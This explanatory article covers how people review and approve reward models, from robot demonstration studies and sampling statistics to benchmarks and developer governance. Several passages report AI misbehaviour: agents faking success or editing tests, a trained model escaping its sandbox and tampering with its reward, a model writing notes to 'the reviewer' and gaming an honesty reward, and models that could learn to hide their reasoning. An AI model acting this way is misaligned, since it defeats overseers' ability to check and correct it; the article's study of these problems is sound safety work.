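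exp(Σ β_i θ_i φ_i(τ))

Here φ_i(τ) measures a feature of the demonstration, such as distance from a laptop, θ_i is how much the person cares about that feature, and β_i is how consistently they attended to it. If β_i is zero, θ_i drops out of the formula, so the demonstrations don't show how much the person cares about the feature. The method therefore identifies features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations and prompts the person for new demonstrations that focus on them.

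Twelve people took part in the study. The researchers told them what the robot should do, which was to keep the mug upright and low over the table and to stay away from people and electronics. Each person then gave new demonstrations under three conditions:

- with no guidance
- after watching the robot carry the mug according to its current reward function
- after hearing which feature the robot was uncertain about

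The researchers added each set of demonstrations to the robot's original data, trained a new reward function, and checked the true reward of the trajectories it scored highest. As a fraction of the range of true rewards among the test trajectories, that reward changed by −0.018 when people had no guidance, −0.016 after they watched the robot, and +0.021 after they were given the explanation. Watching the robot therefore helped no more than having no guidance, and demonstrations in both conditions made the reward function slightly worse on average.

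The gain from the explanation is small, about 2% of the range, and most of it seems to come from the learning algorithm. When a person had heard the explanation, the algorithm treated their demonstrations as mainly about the named feature and gave that feature more weight. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations produced a change of −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The study therefore provides little evidence that the explanation improved people's demonstrations, though it provides better evidence that the algorithm benefits from being given information about what a demonstration is about.

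People's own accounts matter more for a reviewer. After the explanation, people overwhelmingly reported emphasising the feature it named, but after watching the robot they often picked the wrong feature as the problem. A reviewer who makes the same mistake may reject a faulty reward model for the wrong reason, and the engineers may then collect more data about the mug's height when the fault concerns the laptop.

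The participants didn't seem to notice how little watching the robot had helped. Five preferred watching, five preferred the explanation and two preferred no guidance. One who preferred watching said that seeing the robot's chosen path made its flaws easier to identify. A reviewer's feeling that a demonstration was informative is therefore poor evidence that it was informative.

Twelve people is a small sample, and each demonstration by the robot showed only one path, so watching it for longer might have helped more. The explanation was also always correct, because the researchers chose the feature themselves instead of using their method to find it. Even a correct explanation could be ambiguous. When the robot was uncertain about "distance to the laptop", some people showed it how to pass at a safe distance, while others showed it how to stay as far away as possible. Merker and colleagues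 suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour.

### Behaviour that looks right

The evidence in these experiments was hard to interpret, but nothing had selected it for being misleading. Optimisation can select for misleading evidence, as it did with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

A reviewer's ordinary error rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose that out of 1,000 clips, 90 show a robot grasping an object, 10 show it only appearing to, and 900 show obvious failures. A reviewer who is fooled by the 10 still judges 99% of the clips correctly. A reward model trained on such judgments will tend to score the 100 apparent successes alike, so about one in ten of its highest-scoring clips will show a fake grasp. If faking is easier to learn than grasping, an agent trained against the model could end up faking nearly every time.

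To detect the fake, the reviewer needs information that the people who gave the feedback didn't have, such as footage from a second camera or a sensor reading that shows whether the object has left the table. Watching the same video more carefully doesn't help, because the fake looks like a success from that angle. For a language model's answer, this information might be the result of running the code or the source of a quotation. If the reviewer can't independently check the outcome, their agreement with the reward model is weak evidence that either is right.

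### Relying on the tool

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. None of the experiments above measured it in people approving a reward model, but one result from Merker and colleagues shows how it could arise. When the robot asked for help with its distance from people, participants became less consistent about everything else. Their average distances from the laptop were 3.4 times as spread out as without guidance.

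They were following their instructions, which told them to concentrate on what the robot didn't understand. But a review tool that highlights one feature could similarly narrow a reviewer's attention. This saves time if the highlighted feature is the faulty one, but otherwise the reviewer may be less likely to find the fault than with no tool. A study in which the explanation is always correct can't measure how often that would happen.

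Showing a confidence score next to each suggestion may not be a good way to tell reviewers when to be careful. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared several kinds of explanation in a large experiment on people working with AI agents, and found benefits from counterfactual explanations but shortcomings in confidence scores. A counterfactual gives reviewers something to check, unlike a confidence score, which they have to take on trust.

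### Traps and countermeasures

**Judging only typical cases.** A reviewer who had seen only the four easiest turns in the tank game would have concluded that they understood the agent without any help. To counter this, reviewers can judge cases in which the decision matters. Anderson and colleagues' 2020 paper describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which people saw how simulated self-driving cars behaved in critical states, such as heavy traffic, where a wrong action would have serious consequences. This helped them place more trust in the better-trained of two agents. The experiment was about comparing agents rather than approving a reward model, but a reviewer can select cases in a similar way, by asking for the situations in which the reward model's scores for the best and worst options differ most and judging those first.

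**Fatigue.** Reviewing more evidence takes more effort, and tired people may stop for reasons unrelated to the model, as some of Shankar and colleagues' participants did. Presenting less at a time is the best-supported countermeasure, since abstractions reduced workload for complex rewards in the 2022 comparison. Anderson and colleagues suggest showing explanations only on request, but they didn't test this. These experiments also don't show how long a person can review before their judgment gets worse. The tank sessions lasted two hours, but the turns differed so much in difficulty that a decline would have been hard to detect. Repeating a few early cases at the end of the session, much as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest for unstable preferences, could also reveal tiredness.

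A reviewer who sees that a clip scored 0.9 may look for reasons why it deserves 0.9. To counter this, the reviewer's judgment can be recorded before the score is revealed. Anderson and colleagues used this order in the tank game, which let them see how often people were wrong. They didn't compare it with showing the agent's choice first, so their study doesn't measure how much bias the order prevents. Still, recording the judgment first adds almost no work and leaves a record of every disagreement. When reviewers see the score and click "agree", as is usual, nobody can tell afterwards whether they made a judgment at all.

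People who review a reward model trained on their own labels will tend to agree with it, even where their labels were wrong. Suppose a user mislabels 10% of cases in a consistent way, and the model learns to copy the user's judgments perfectly. The user will agree with the model on every case, even though it is wrong on 10% of them. Checking new cases won't reveal these errors if the user makes the same mistakes on those.

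How well people review a model of their own wishes, trained on their own feedback, is still an open question, even though Reddy and colleagues designed their method for this situation. None of the experiments above tested it. The researchers wrote the reward function for the tank game. Merker and colleagues' participants corrected a reward function that had started from a fixed set of demonstrations, and they were working towards objectives that the researchers had given them.

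A second reviewer is the natural countermeasure. If the second person also gets 10% of yes-or-no cases wrong, but independently of the first, they will disagree with the model on 18% of cases. Half of those disagreements will be the model's errors and half the second reviewer's, so somebody has to look at each disputed case again. A second reviewer doesn't help if both people make the same mistakes. For example, two reviewers who watch the same blurry video may both miss the same hazard, and will then both agree with the model.

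## How much testing an approval needs

Even two careful reviewers can look at too few cases. Before a review begins, someone should decide how many cases it will cover, how to choose them, and what result counts as a pass.

### Three hundred clean trajectories

Suppose a reviewer watches 300 randomly drawn trajectories and finds no faults. If a fraction p of all trajectories contain a fault, the chance of seeing 300 without one is (1 − p)^300. For p = 1% this is just under 5%, so the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, if n trajectories contain no faults, the 95% upper limit on the fault rate is about 3/n.

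Whether 1% is low enough depends on how the agent uses the reward model. If a fault is present in 1 of 1,000 trajectories, a reviewer who watches 300 has a 1 − 0.999^300, or 26%, chance of seeing it. The agent evaluates far more trajectories than the reviewer does. In the apple-eating experiment of Rahtz and colleagues, the agent's planner compares 128 random futures, carries out the first 50 steps of the best one, and plans again. In an episode of the maximum 900 steps, it plans 18 times and compares 2,304 futures, so the chance that at least one contains the fault is 1 − 0.999^2304, or 90%. If the reward model scores that future highest, the agent chooses it.

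For the chance of meeting the fault to fall to 5% per episode, the fault would have to be rarer than about 1 in 45,000. Showing this by random sampling would require about 135,000 clips without the fault. Contractors in that experiment took 90 seconds to sketch a clip, and at that rate the review would take about 3,400 hours.

These figures assume that every trajectory is an independent draw with the same chance of containing the fault, which isn't quite true because all 128 futures at a planning step start from the same place. In the extreme case, either all of them contain the fault or none do. An episode then amounts to only 18 draws, and the chance of meeting the fault in it falls to 1.8%. Over 100 episodes the chance is 83%, and when the fault does appear, the agent has no future without it to choose.

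The reviewer's clips can be related too, so 300 clips from ten starting positions are weaker evidence than 300 clips from 300 positions. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises the fault whenever it appears. A reviewer who notices half the faults can claim only that the rate is below about 2%.

Reviewing the highest-scoring cases avoids most of this work. A program can generate 2,304 random futures, score them all and show the reviewer the one with the highest score. Under the same assumptions, the reviewer watches one clip and has a 90% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1 in 1,000 futures, provided the reward model scores that fault above everything else. A stronger search, like the one in ReQueST, can find even rarer faults.

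An approval still needs random cases, because clips chosen for their high scores don't show how often faults occur or what lower-scoring behaviour looks like.

### A short test with a guarantee

Random sampling treats each mistake as unrelated to the others. If the reward has a simple known structure, one answer can settle many cases at once. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) uses this to design a "driver's test", a short set of questions that any robot can take. In the paper, a robot counts as aligned if it does as well as possible under the person's reward from every starting state. A looser version lets it fall short by at most a chosen amount ε.

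They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose a robot crosses a garden, and the only features are the number of steps on the path and the number on the lawn. The owner scores a path step −1 and a lawn step −3. The test has two questions:

1. Four steps on the path or two on the lawn? The owner prefers the path (−4 against −6).
2. Eight steps on the path or two on the lawn? The owner prefers the lawn (−6 against −8).

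A robot that gives the same answers as the owner must treat a lawn step as worse than two path steps but better than four. Its weights for a path step and a lawn step could be −1 and −2.5, or −10 and −39, and the test wouldn't distinguish them. This doesn't matter if every choice of route in this garden trades a lawn step for at most two path steps or at least four, because the robot and the owner then agree on every route.

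The robot's two weights can be plotted as a point on a plane. Each question corresponds to a straight line through the origin, and the owner's answer determines which side of the line the point must be on. The two lines enclose a wedge, and any robot whose weights fall inside it passes. With more features, the lines become planes and the wedge becomes a cone with flat sides.

To find the questions for a larger task, a program goes through every state s, every action a that is best there under the person's reward, and every worse action b. For each action it calculates Φ, the discounted total of each feature that would follow if the robot took that action and then behaved as the person wants. The robot's weights w′ must satisfy

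w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

for all of these combinations. Most of the inequalities follow from a few others, so the program can discard them. The inequality has to be strict because a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, and would otherwise pass.

In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a robot on an island earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each ground square and 50 for each water square it crosses. Two comparisons are enough to certify any robot there. One checks that the robot prefers reaching the goal to crossing more ground, and the other checks that it prefers crossing ground to crossing water.

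The guarantee requires that the robot act optimally for its own reward, that this reward be a weighted sum of features it shares with the person, and that the tester have enough access to the robot. Access to the weights, scores for individual states, the robot's estimates of future reward, or its preferences between trajectories is enough. Scores are easy to get from a reward model, and with k features the tester needs at most k scores to solve for the weights. Watching the robot's actions is not enough for an exact guarantee, because it may act differently the next time it reaches the same state.

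Brown and colleagues tried these tests on many random grids. The tests based on weights or preferences were always right, but those based on actions sometimes passed a misaligned robot.

All of this assumes that the person's reward function is written down, which is rarely the case for someone reviewing a reward model. If the person can only compare trajectories, a program first collects comparisons, estimates the person's weights from them, drops the comparisons that are too close to matter, and removes the redundant ones. In a driving simulator with a simulated person, one test built this way classified every reward function correctly with six questions, selected from 100 comparisons. Collecting more than 50 comparisons hardly improved accuracy. In a first pilot with real human judgments, the test was right only 72% of the time, so the procedure would need a lot of improvement before anyone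 relied on it for approval.

A pass also applies only to the environment the program built the test for. In a new garden where a detour adds three path steps for each lawn step it avoids, two robots that passed could take different routes. Brown and colleagues prove that two questions can be enough for an infinite family of environments with the same states and reward. But the tester must be able to build the test environments and read the robot's entire policy in each, so the result shows only what is possible in principle.

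### When the features are unknown

Suppose the garden robot's reward model also responds to hedgehogs, and neither question includes one. The robot can answer both correctly whatever weight it gives to hedgehogs, even if it gives a large positive weight to running them over. The proof is still valid, but it only covers rewards based on path and lawn steps, so it doesn't apply to this robot's reward.

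Brown and colleagues call shared features their biggest assumption. They point out that the features can be complicated, and that the last layer of a neural network often computes a weighted sum of learned features. The mathematics therefore applies to a neural reward model, but the reviewer has nothing to compare the model's weights with, because a person has no opinion about how much weight a particular activation should get.

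They also cite methods that let robots detect when a person's feedback doesn't fit the known features and ask what is missing. These methods help when the missing feature affects the person's answers. In the hedgehog case, it affects only the reward model, and the person's answers about paths and lawns fit the known features. Someone would have to inspect the model or search for its highest-scoring behaviour to find the missing feature.

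### Stopping when regret is probably small

A short test gives a pass or a fail, but a reviewer may want to know how much the agent could lose, given what the person has shown it so far. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) estimate this loss from demonstrations and use the estimate to decide when to stop collecting them.

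Their method keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of settling on one. It assumes that the person chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to

exp(β Q(s, a))

where Q is the total reward that would follow under the candidate reward function, and β is how reliably the person chooses well. Rewards that make the demonstrated actions look sensible become more probable. If the demonstrations are ambiguous, very different rewards remain probable.

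The robot then follows the policy that is best for the single most probable reward. To measure how bad that policy could be, the method calculates its regret under each of many rewards sampled from the distribution:

regret = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random)

V is the average total reward of a policy. The ratio is 0 when the robot does as well as possible and 1 when it does no better than acting at random. Dividing removes the reward's arbitrary units, so a person can set a limit such as "at most 10% of the gap".

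Finally, the method sorts the regrets from lowest to highest and takes a high percentile. With 1,000 samples, the 95th percentile would be roughly the 950th value, but another 1,000 samples would give a slightly different estimate. To allow for this, the method uses about the 961st value instead, which is at or above the true percentile with 95% confidence. If that value is below the limit, the robot reports that it has seen enough.

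Trinh and colleagues compared the regret rule with two simpler ones. The first stops when the robot's policy has stayed the same over several demonstrations, and the second stops when the policy matches demonstrations held back as a test. In simulated tasks, the first rule often stopped with a bad policy, because consecutive demonstrations could repeat the same information. The second rule was about as accurate as the regret rule but needed more demonstrations, at least 25% more in the tasks with discrete states.

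Earlier mathematical bounds were too cautious to use. One required more than 1.6 million demonstrations to guarantee a regret of at most 10% on Trinh and colleagues' grids.

Eleven people then taught simulated robots with all three rules, without knowing which was in use. With a 30% regret limit, the new rule let them stop after demonstrations in 22% of the states on a grid and 25% in a driving task, compared with 45% to 69% for the other rules. They gave its policies average ratings of 4.31 and 4.15 out of 5, higher than for either alternative, but the differences were not statistically significant.

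In the driving task, 8% of the actions participants demonstrated were suboptimal under the reward function they were supposed to be teaching, even though some participants had designed that function themselves. In a separate simulation, the rule wrongly signaled success less than 5% of the time as long as no more than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

A reviewer could use this rule as a pass mark, but it ignores how bad the highest regrets are. Suppose the robot's policy has a regret of 5% under 970 of the 1,000 sampled rewards and is worse than random under the other 30. The 961st-lowest regret is still 5%, so the robot passes if the limit is 10%, even though there is a 3% chance that the person's objective is one under which it does worse than random. That may be acceptable for a household robot, but a reviewer who cares about the worst outcomes should also look at the 30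 highest regrets.

The method also gives no probability to rewards outside the form it assumes, which is again a weighted sum of shared features. If the person cares about hedgehogs and the list of features doesn't include them, more demonstrations will make the robot more confident in a reward that leaves hedgehogs out.

Applying the idea to neural reward models is hard. An ensemble resembles a set of sampled rewards, but ReQueST used only four networks. Even if these were random samples from the distribution, the largest of their four regrets would have only a 19% chance of reaching the 95th percentile. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 samples. Each sample also requires finding the best policy for that reward, and Trinh and colleagues already describe the sampling as slow for their small tasks.

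### Measuring the distance to the true reward

If the true reward were available, a reviewer could compare it with the reward model directly and set a maximum distance. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced such a distance, called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which doesn't require training an agent. It first removes any potential shaping by replacing each reward with

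R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn at random. Shaping raises some of these terms by exactly as much as it lowers others, so it cancels. The method then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a set of test transitions, and the distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so two rewards that differ only in scale and shaping have a distance of 0. The maximum distance is 1.

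A small distance guarantees a small regret, with a limit of

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K is at least 1 and grows when the test transitions are unlike the ones the agents will meet. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards of +1 or −1, an agent's total lies between −100 and 100, so regret can't exceed 200 in any case. A correlation of 0.98 gives D = 0.1 and a regret limit of 160, even in the best case of K = 1. The guarantee is of little use as a pass mark, because guaranteeing a regret of 2 would require a correlation of about 0.999997.

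The distance itself was more informative in experiments. The researchers used a maze in which a point has to go round a wall to a goal, and measured how far several rewards were from the true one. They did this with transitions from an agent moving at random, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two. They then trained agents on each reward:

| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return of trained agent |
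|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | −5.19 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The researchers built Mirage to defeat the method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. An agent moving at random seldom gets that far, and an expert has no reason to go there. On either set of transitions, Mirage looks better than the reward learned from comparisons, but an agent trained on it does terribly. The mixture exposes the fault because the expert's moves lead around the wall and the random moves then stray from the route. As with the 300 clips, the test data can leave out the fault, and a more elaborate formula doesn't help when they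 do.

Another problem with EPIC is that its averages include jumps between states that no agent could make. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned model's outputs are inaccurate on transitions so unlike its training data. Skalse and colleagues also show that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on worst-case regret, as they define it.

For human approval, though, the main obstacle is the same as for calculating regret, because the formula needs the true reward and the user can't supply it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* suggests building an expensive stand-in from a large amount of human data and measuring cheaper models against it. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and the model is within 0.05 of the stand-in, the model is within 0.10 of the true reward. But showing that the stand-in is within 0.05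 of the true reward is the original problem again. The paper also suggests grouping models trained by different methods and trusting the largest group. Like the networks in an ensemble, though, those models can share a mistake if they learned from the same labels.

### Comparing rankings

A user who can't write down a reward function can usually put some trajectories in order. Muslimani and colleagues use such a ranking as the standard in their trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how far a reward function agrees with it:

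coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y the pairs that only the person ties. The measure is Kendall's τ adjusted for ties, so it again runs from −1 to 1. Potential shaping doesn't affect it in endless tasks if the two trajectories in each pair start in the same way.

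In their example, a self-driving car's reward function gives 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A way of driving that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked, although most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

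To test whether the coefficient helps, the researchers asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid task about finding food and water. The participants had seen 12 trajectories ranked by an "expert". When shown only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When also shown the coefficient, they picked it 93% of the time and reported a lower workload. However, the expert's ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so it contained none of the mistakes a person would make.

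In a harder test, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), one of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. Eleven practitioners with advanced degrees then adjusted the eight weights of a reward function until they were satisfied that it matched those preferences. All eleven could see the total reward of both clips in every pair, and six could also see the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's reward functions landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042, one-sided).

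The groups were small and the results within each varied a lot. Still, the five people without the coefficient had enough information and the professional qualifications to work it out themselves. They adjusted their weights about 50 times on average, said they were satisfied, and ended up with rewards that mostly didn't work. A single number that summarises the disagreements seems a better guide to when to stop.

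The same researchers also used a smooth version of the coefficient as a training objective, and the resulting reward models matched or beat those trained with the usual formula. For a model trained this way, a reviewer should calculate the coefficient on comparisons not used in training, since a high value on the training comparisons only shows that the training worked.

The coefficient gives all pairs equal weight, but the agent's choice depends mostly on which behaviours score highest. In the earlier example of 1,000 behaviours, the one misplaced harmful behaviour puts at most 999 of 499,500 pairs in the wrong order, so the coefficient is at least 0.996 even though the agent picks that behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients from 12 trajectories were close to those from 1,200 in their grid task, so a small sample may be enough to measure average agreement. But 12 trajectories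 drawn at random from the 1,000 would include the harmful one only 1.2% of the time. The ranked set therefore needs to include some of the reward model's highest-scoring behaviours, and the reviewer needs to see which pairs are in the wrong order as well as how many.

### Benchmarks for language models

People choosing a reward model for a language model often start from a benchmark score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. In the last category, it has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another. For example, "red" and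 "green" should get similar scores as colours of the rainbow.

The best model in the paper averaged 84.1% overall but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". That category has 160 prompts, so a score near 55% has a margin of error of about eight points. Small differences in this category don't justify choosing one model over another.

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts its usefulness in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, with 16 answers per prompt, the average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. *RM-Bench* (2024) had found a similar relationship on code and maths with its own benchmark.

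In training, however, a higher benchmark score did not always produce a better language model. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model by reinforcement learning. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Results dropped sharply when the reward model had been built on a different base model from the one being trained, or had learned from different prompts than those used in the reinforcement learning. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly for this reason.

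These results probably make the reward models look better than they are, because the researchers reported the best version of the language model saved during each training run. Finding that version required measuring the language model's true performance, which someone who has to approve the reward model beforehand can't do.

Other evidence suggests caution. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with training results. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* found a negative correlation for RewardBench 2 as well. Malik and colleagues also cite work by Razin and colleagues showing that a reward model that gives nearly the same score to all of a language model's answers provides little to learn from, even if it ranks them correctly.

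It is reasonable to reject a reward model for a low benchmark score, but a high score is mainly a reason to test it further. Malik and colleagues advise against simply downloading the top-ranked model, and suggest following its recipe to build one that fits the language model being trained.

A reviewer can also do that further testing with little effort by using best-of-N sampling. The reviewer takes 300 prompts from the intended use, has the language model write 16 answers to each, and reads only the answer that the reward model scores highest. This takes as much reading as 300 random answers but draws on 4,800. If 1 answer in 1,000 contains a trick that the reward model scores above any honest answer, the reviewer has a 99% chance of seeing the trick, compared with 26% when reading 300 random answers. This works only for tricks that the language model already produces before training.

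## Who should approve, when, and on what record

Suppose a reviewer reads the 300 answers that a reward model scores highest and finds two that cheat. Someone then has to decide whether to repair the reward model, restrict its use or go ahead anyway. No established standard covers this decision. The scheme below synthesizes the evidence about reward models, but nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions.

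### Four questions and four outcomes

The reviewer answers these questions:

1. How bad would a mistake in the reward model be, and could anyone undo it?
2. Would the reviewer recognise the mistake?
3. How much will deployment differ from what the reviewer saw?
4. How hard will the agent optimise the score?

Developers' published scales of harm start too high to help much with the first question. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on the most dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A faulty reward model can do plenty of harm below that level, for example by teaching an agent to delete a customer's files. But OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also gives priority to risks that are, among other things, "instantaneous or irremediable", and that criterion is useful for smaller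 harms too. Whether someone can undo a harm also depends on how soon they notice it, since an engineer can restore a deleted file from a backup only until the backup expires.

A review that finds no problems is worth little if the reviewer can't tell a fake grasp from a real one.

The earlier example of a top-scoring trick that appears in 1 answer in 1,000 also illustrates the fourth. If an assistant sends the highest-scoring of 16 answers, the user gets the trick 1.6% of the time. If it sends the highest-scoring of 1,000, the user gets it 63% of the time. If the developer trains the assistant against the score, the trick may end up in nearly every answer. A reward model can therefore be good enough for choosing between answers but unfit for training.

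A reviewer can approve a model outright if mistakes would do little harm or be easy to undo, and the review covered the situations the agent will meet. If the model did well under review but will face new situations or strong optimisation, the reviewer can approve it with limits on where the agent works, what it may do without asking, or how long it trains before the next review.

When the reviewer finds a fault that better labels would correct, they send the model back for more feedback. They refuse approval when more feedback can't fix the fault, for example when nobody available can recognise the mistake and the new labels would therefore contain it too.

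### A warehouse robot and a coding grader

The robot in this example moves goods from shelves into bins, and its reward model scores camera images on whether the right item arrived undamaged. The grader scores a coding agent's programs, and the developer uses the scores to train the agent.

| | Warehouse robot | Coding grader |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Crushed goods are cheap, but an injury may be permanent | Engineers can fix bad code, but cheating may spread to other tasks |
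| Recognising a mistake | Usually possible, with a second camera and a scale under the bin | Often hard, because code that cheats can pass the tests |
| New situations | New goods in the same building | Customers' own code and tools |
| Optimisation | A planner picks the best of a few hundred futures | A long training run |
| Outcome | Approve within limits | Return for more feedback, or refuse if the agent can edit the tests |

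The reviewer could approve the robot's reward model for the goods it was tested on, in aisles closed to people. If people do enter the aisles, a separate sensor should stop the arm when someone comes near, whatever the reward model outputs. People rarely step in front of the arm, so a few hundred clips may not show it happening.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests that the grader is not less dangerous just because it only marks code. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company deliberately trained a large language model on 80 flawed environments, each made up of a training task and the reward for completing it. Models had already cheated in some of these environments during real training, and reviewers had found that cheating was possible in the others. In simulations afterwards, the trained model broke out of its sandbox (a sealed-off computer system),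 attacked other systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

One bad grader among many good ones would presumably have a much smaller effect than eighty flawed environments together. Anthropic also doesn't think that cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour. Still, a faulty grader may cause harm beyond bad code.

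If the reviewer finds two cheating programs among the 300 that the grader scores highest, they can label the two, ask for more examples of the same kind and return the grader for retraining. But if the agent has permission to edit the tests, more labels may only teach the grader to recognise the edits that were labelled, so the reviewer should refuse approval until the engineers remove that permission.

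Both decisions should come before training, because rejecting a reward model afterwards means discarding the training too, which is harder to do the longer the training has run. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to game a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed training from an earlier version of the model.

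### Choosing the reviewer

The user who gave the labels knows the objective better than anyone else, and they may be the only reviewer needed for a robot that folds their own shirts. But they will tend to approve a model that has copied their mistakes, and they may not understand the harm it could cause. For example, someone who wants a robot to work faster may not know how much force its arm can safely use near people.

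An independent expert can recognise such harms and has not spent weeks labelling clips for this model. But experts can mistake their own preferences for the user's. For example, a programmer may reject a reward model because it accepts an unfashionable coding style that the user likes. The expert should therefore judge whether the code works and is safe, and leave matters of taste to the user.

The developer's team has to produce most of the evidence because it can search for high-scoring behaviour, alter inputs and look inside the network. But it also wants to start training, and if it decides alone, it can choose both the evidence and the standard for passing without anyone noticing if either is weak.

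An outside auditor can notice a gap in the team's reasoning. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally shown some of its graders the chain of thought, the working that a language model writes before it answers. Training on those graders' scores might teach a model to hide its real reasoning. OpenAI looked for this effect, and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reviewed the evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Redwood agreed that the evidence ruled out a huge and easily measured effect, but the evidence could not rule out one that was too weak for OpenAI's methods to detect and still strong enough to make the model's reasoning much harder to monitor.

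Auditors depend on the developer for access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the terms of agreements OpenAI signed with four outside organisations in November 2026. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers, and will publish a report on it. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

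Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised. METR, another of the four, has "employee-like access" at Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, but Anthropic staff are not supposed to share some information with METR, such as model architectures.

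When a reward model could have serious consequences, it makes sense to divide the work of approving it. The team prepares the evidence, the user and an expert both judge the cases, and someone without a stake in the schedule can veto the result. An auditor can then check a sample of approvals. This process is slow, and it would be far too much for a low-stakes system such as a T-shirt robot.

### Who decides for a language model

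In practice, a chatbot's reward models have to satisfy the developer's staff. Paid annotators compare answers under the company's instructions, engineers write graders and build environments, and managers decide whether training may begin. Users rarely see the reward models, and although they may click a thumbs-up button, the developer decides how to use that feedback.

At Anthropic, software checks every environment before and during training, and a person decides what to do about those it flags. By spring 2026, staff were building environments faster than this system could vet them. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration errors, and each fixed environment had to be certified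 again before it could be used in another training run. Rewards and environments now have to meet an agreed specification.

This kind of certification resembles approval of a reward model, but it covers the whole environment, not only the learned function. Anthropic doesn't say in its post who certifies an environment or what it takes to pass. It does acknowledge that reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also counts these environment evaluations among its evidence about Mythos Preview itself.

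OpenAI has published guidelines for the wider decision of whether a whole reinforcement learning run may go ahead. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) borrows the idea of a safety case from older industries such as aviation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI says it is still working towards safety cases for training.

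Graders are one part of the safety case OpenAI proposes for a training run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that people and AI agents review the training data, that developers adjust graders to penalise attempts to hack the task, and that automated graders never see the chain of thought. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior leaders, including the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the safety case, and that each could veto the run. In their performance reviews, the leaders in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and any incidents.

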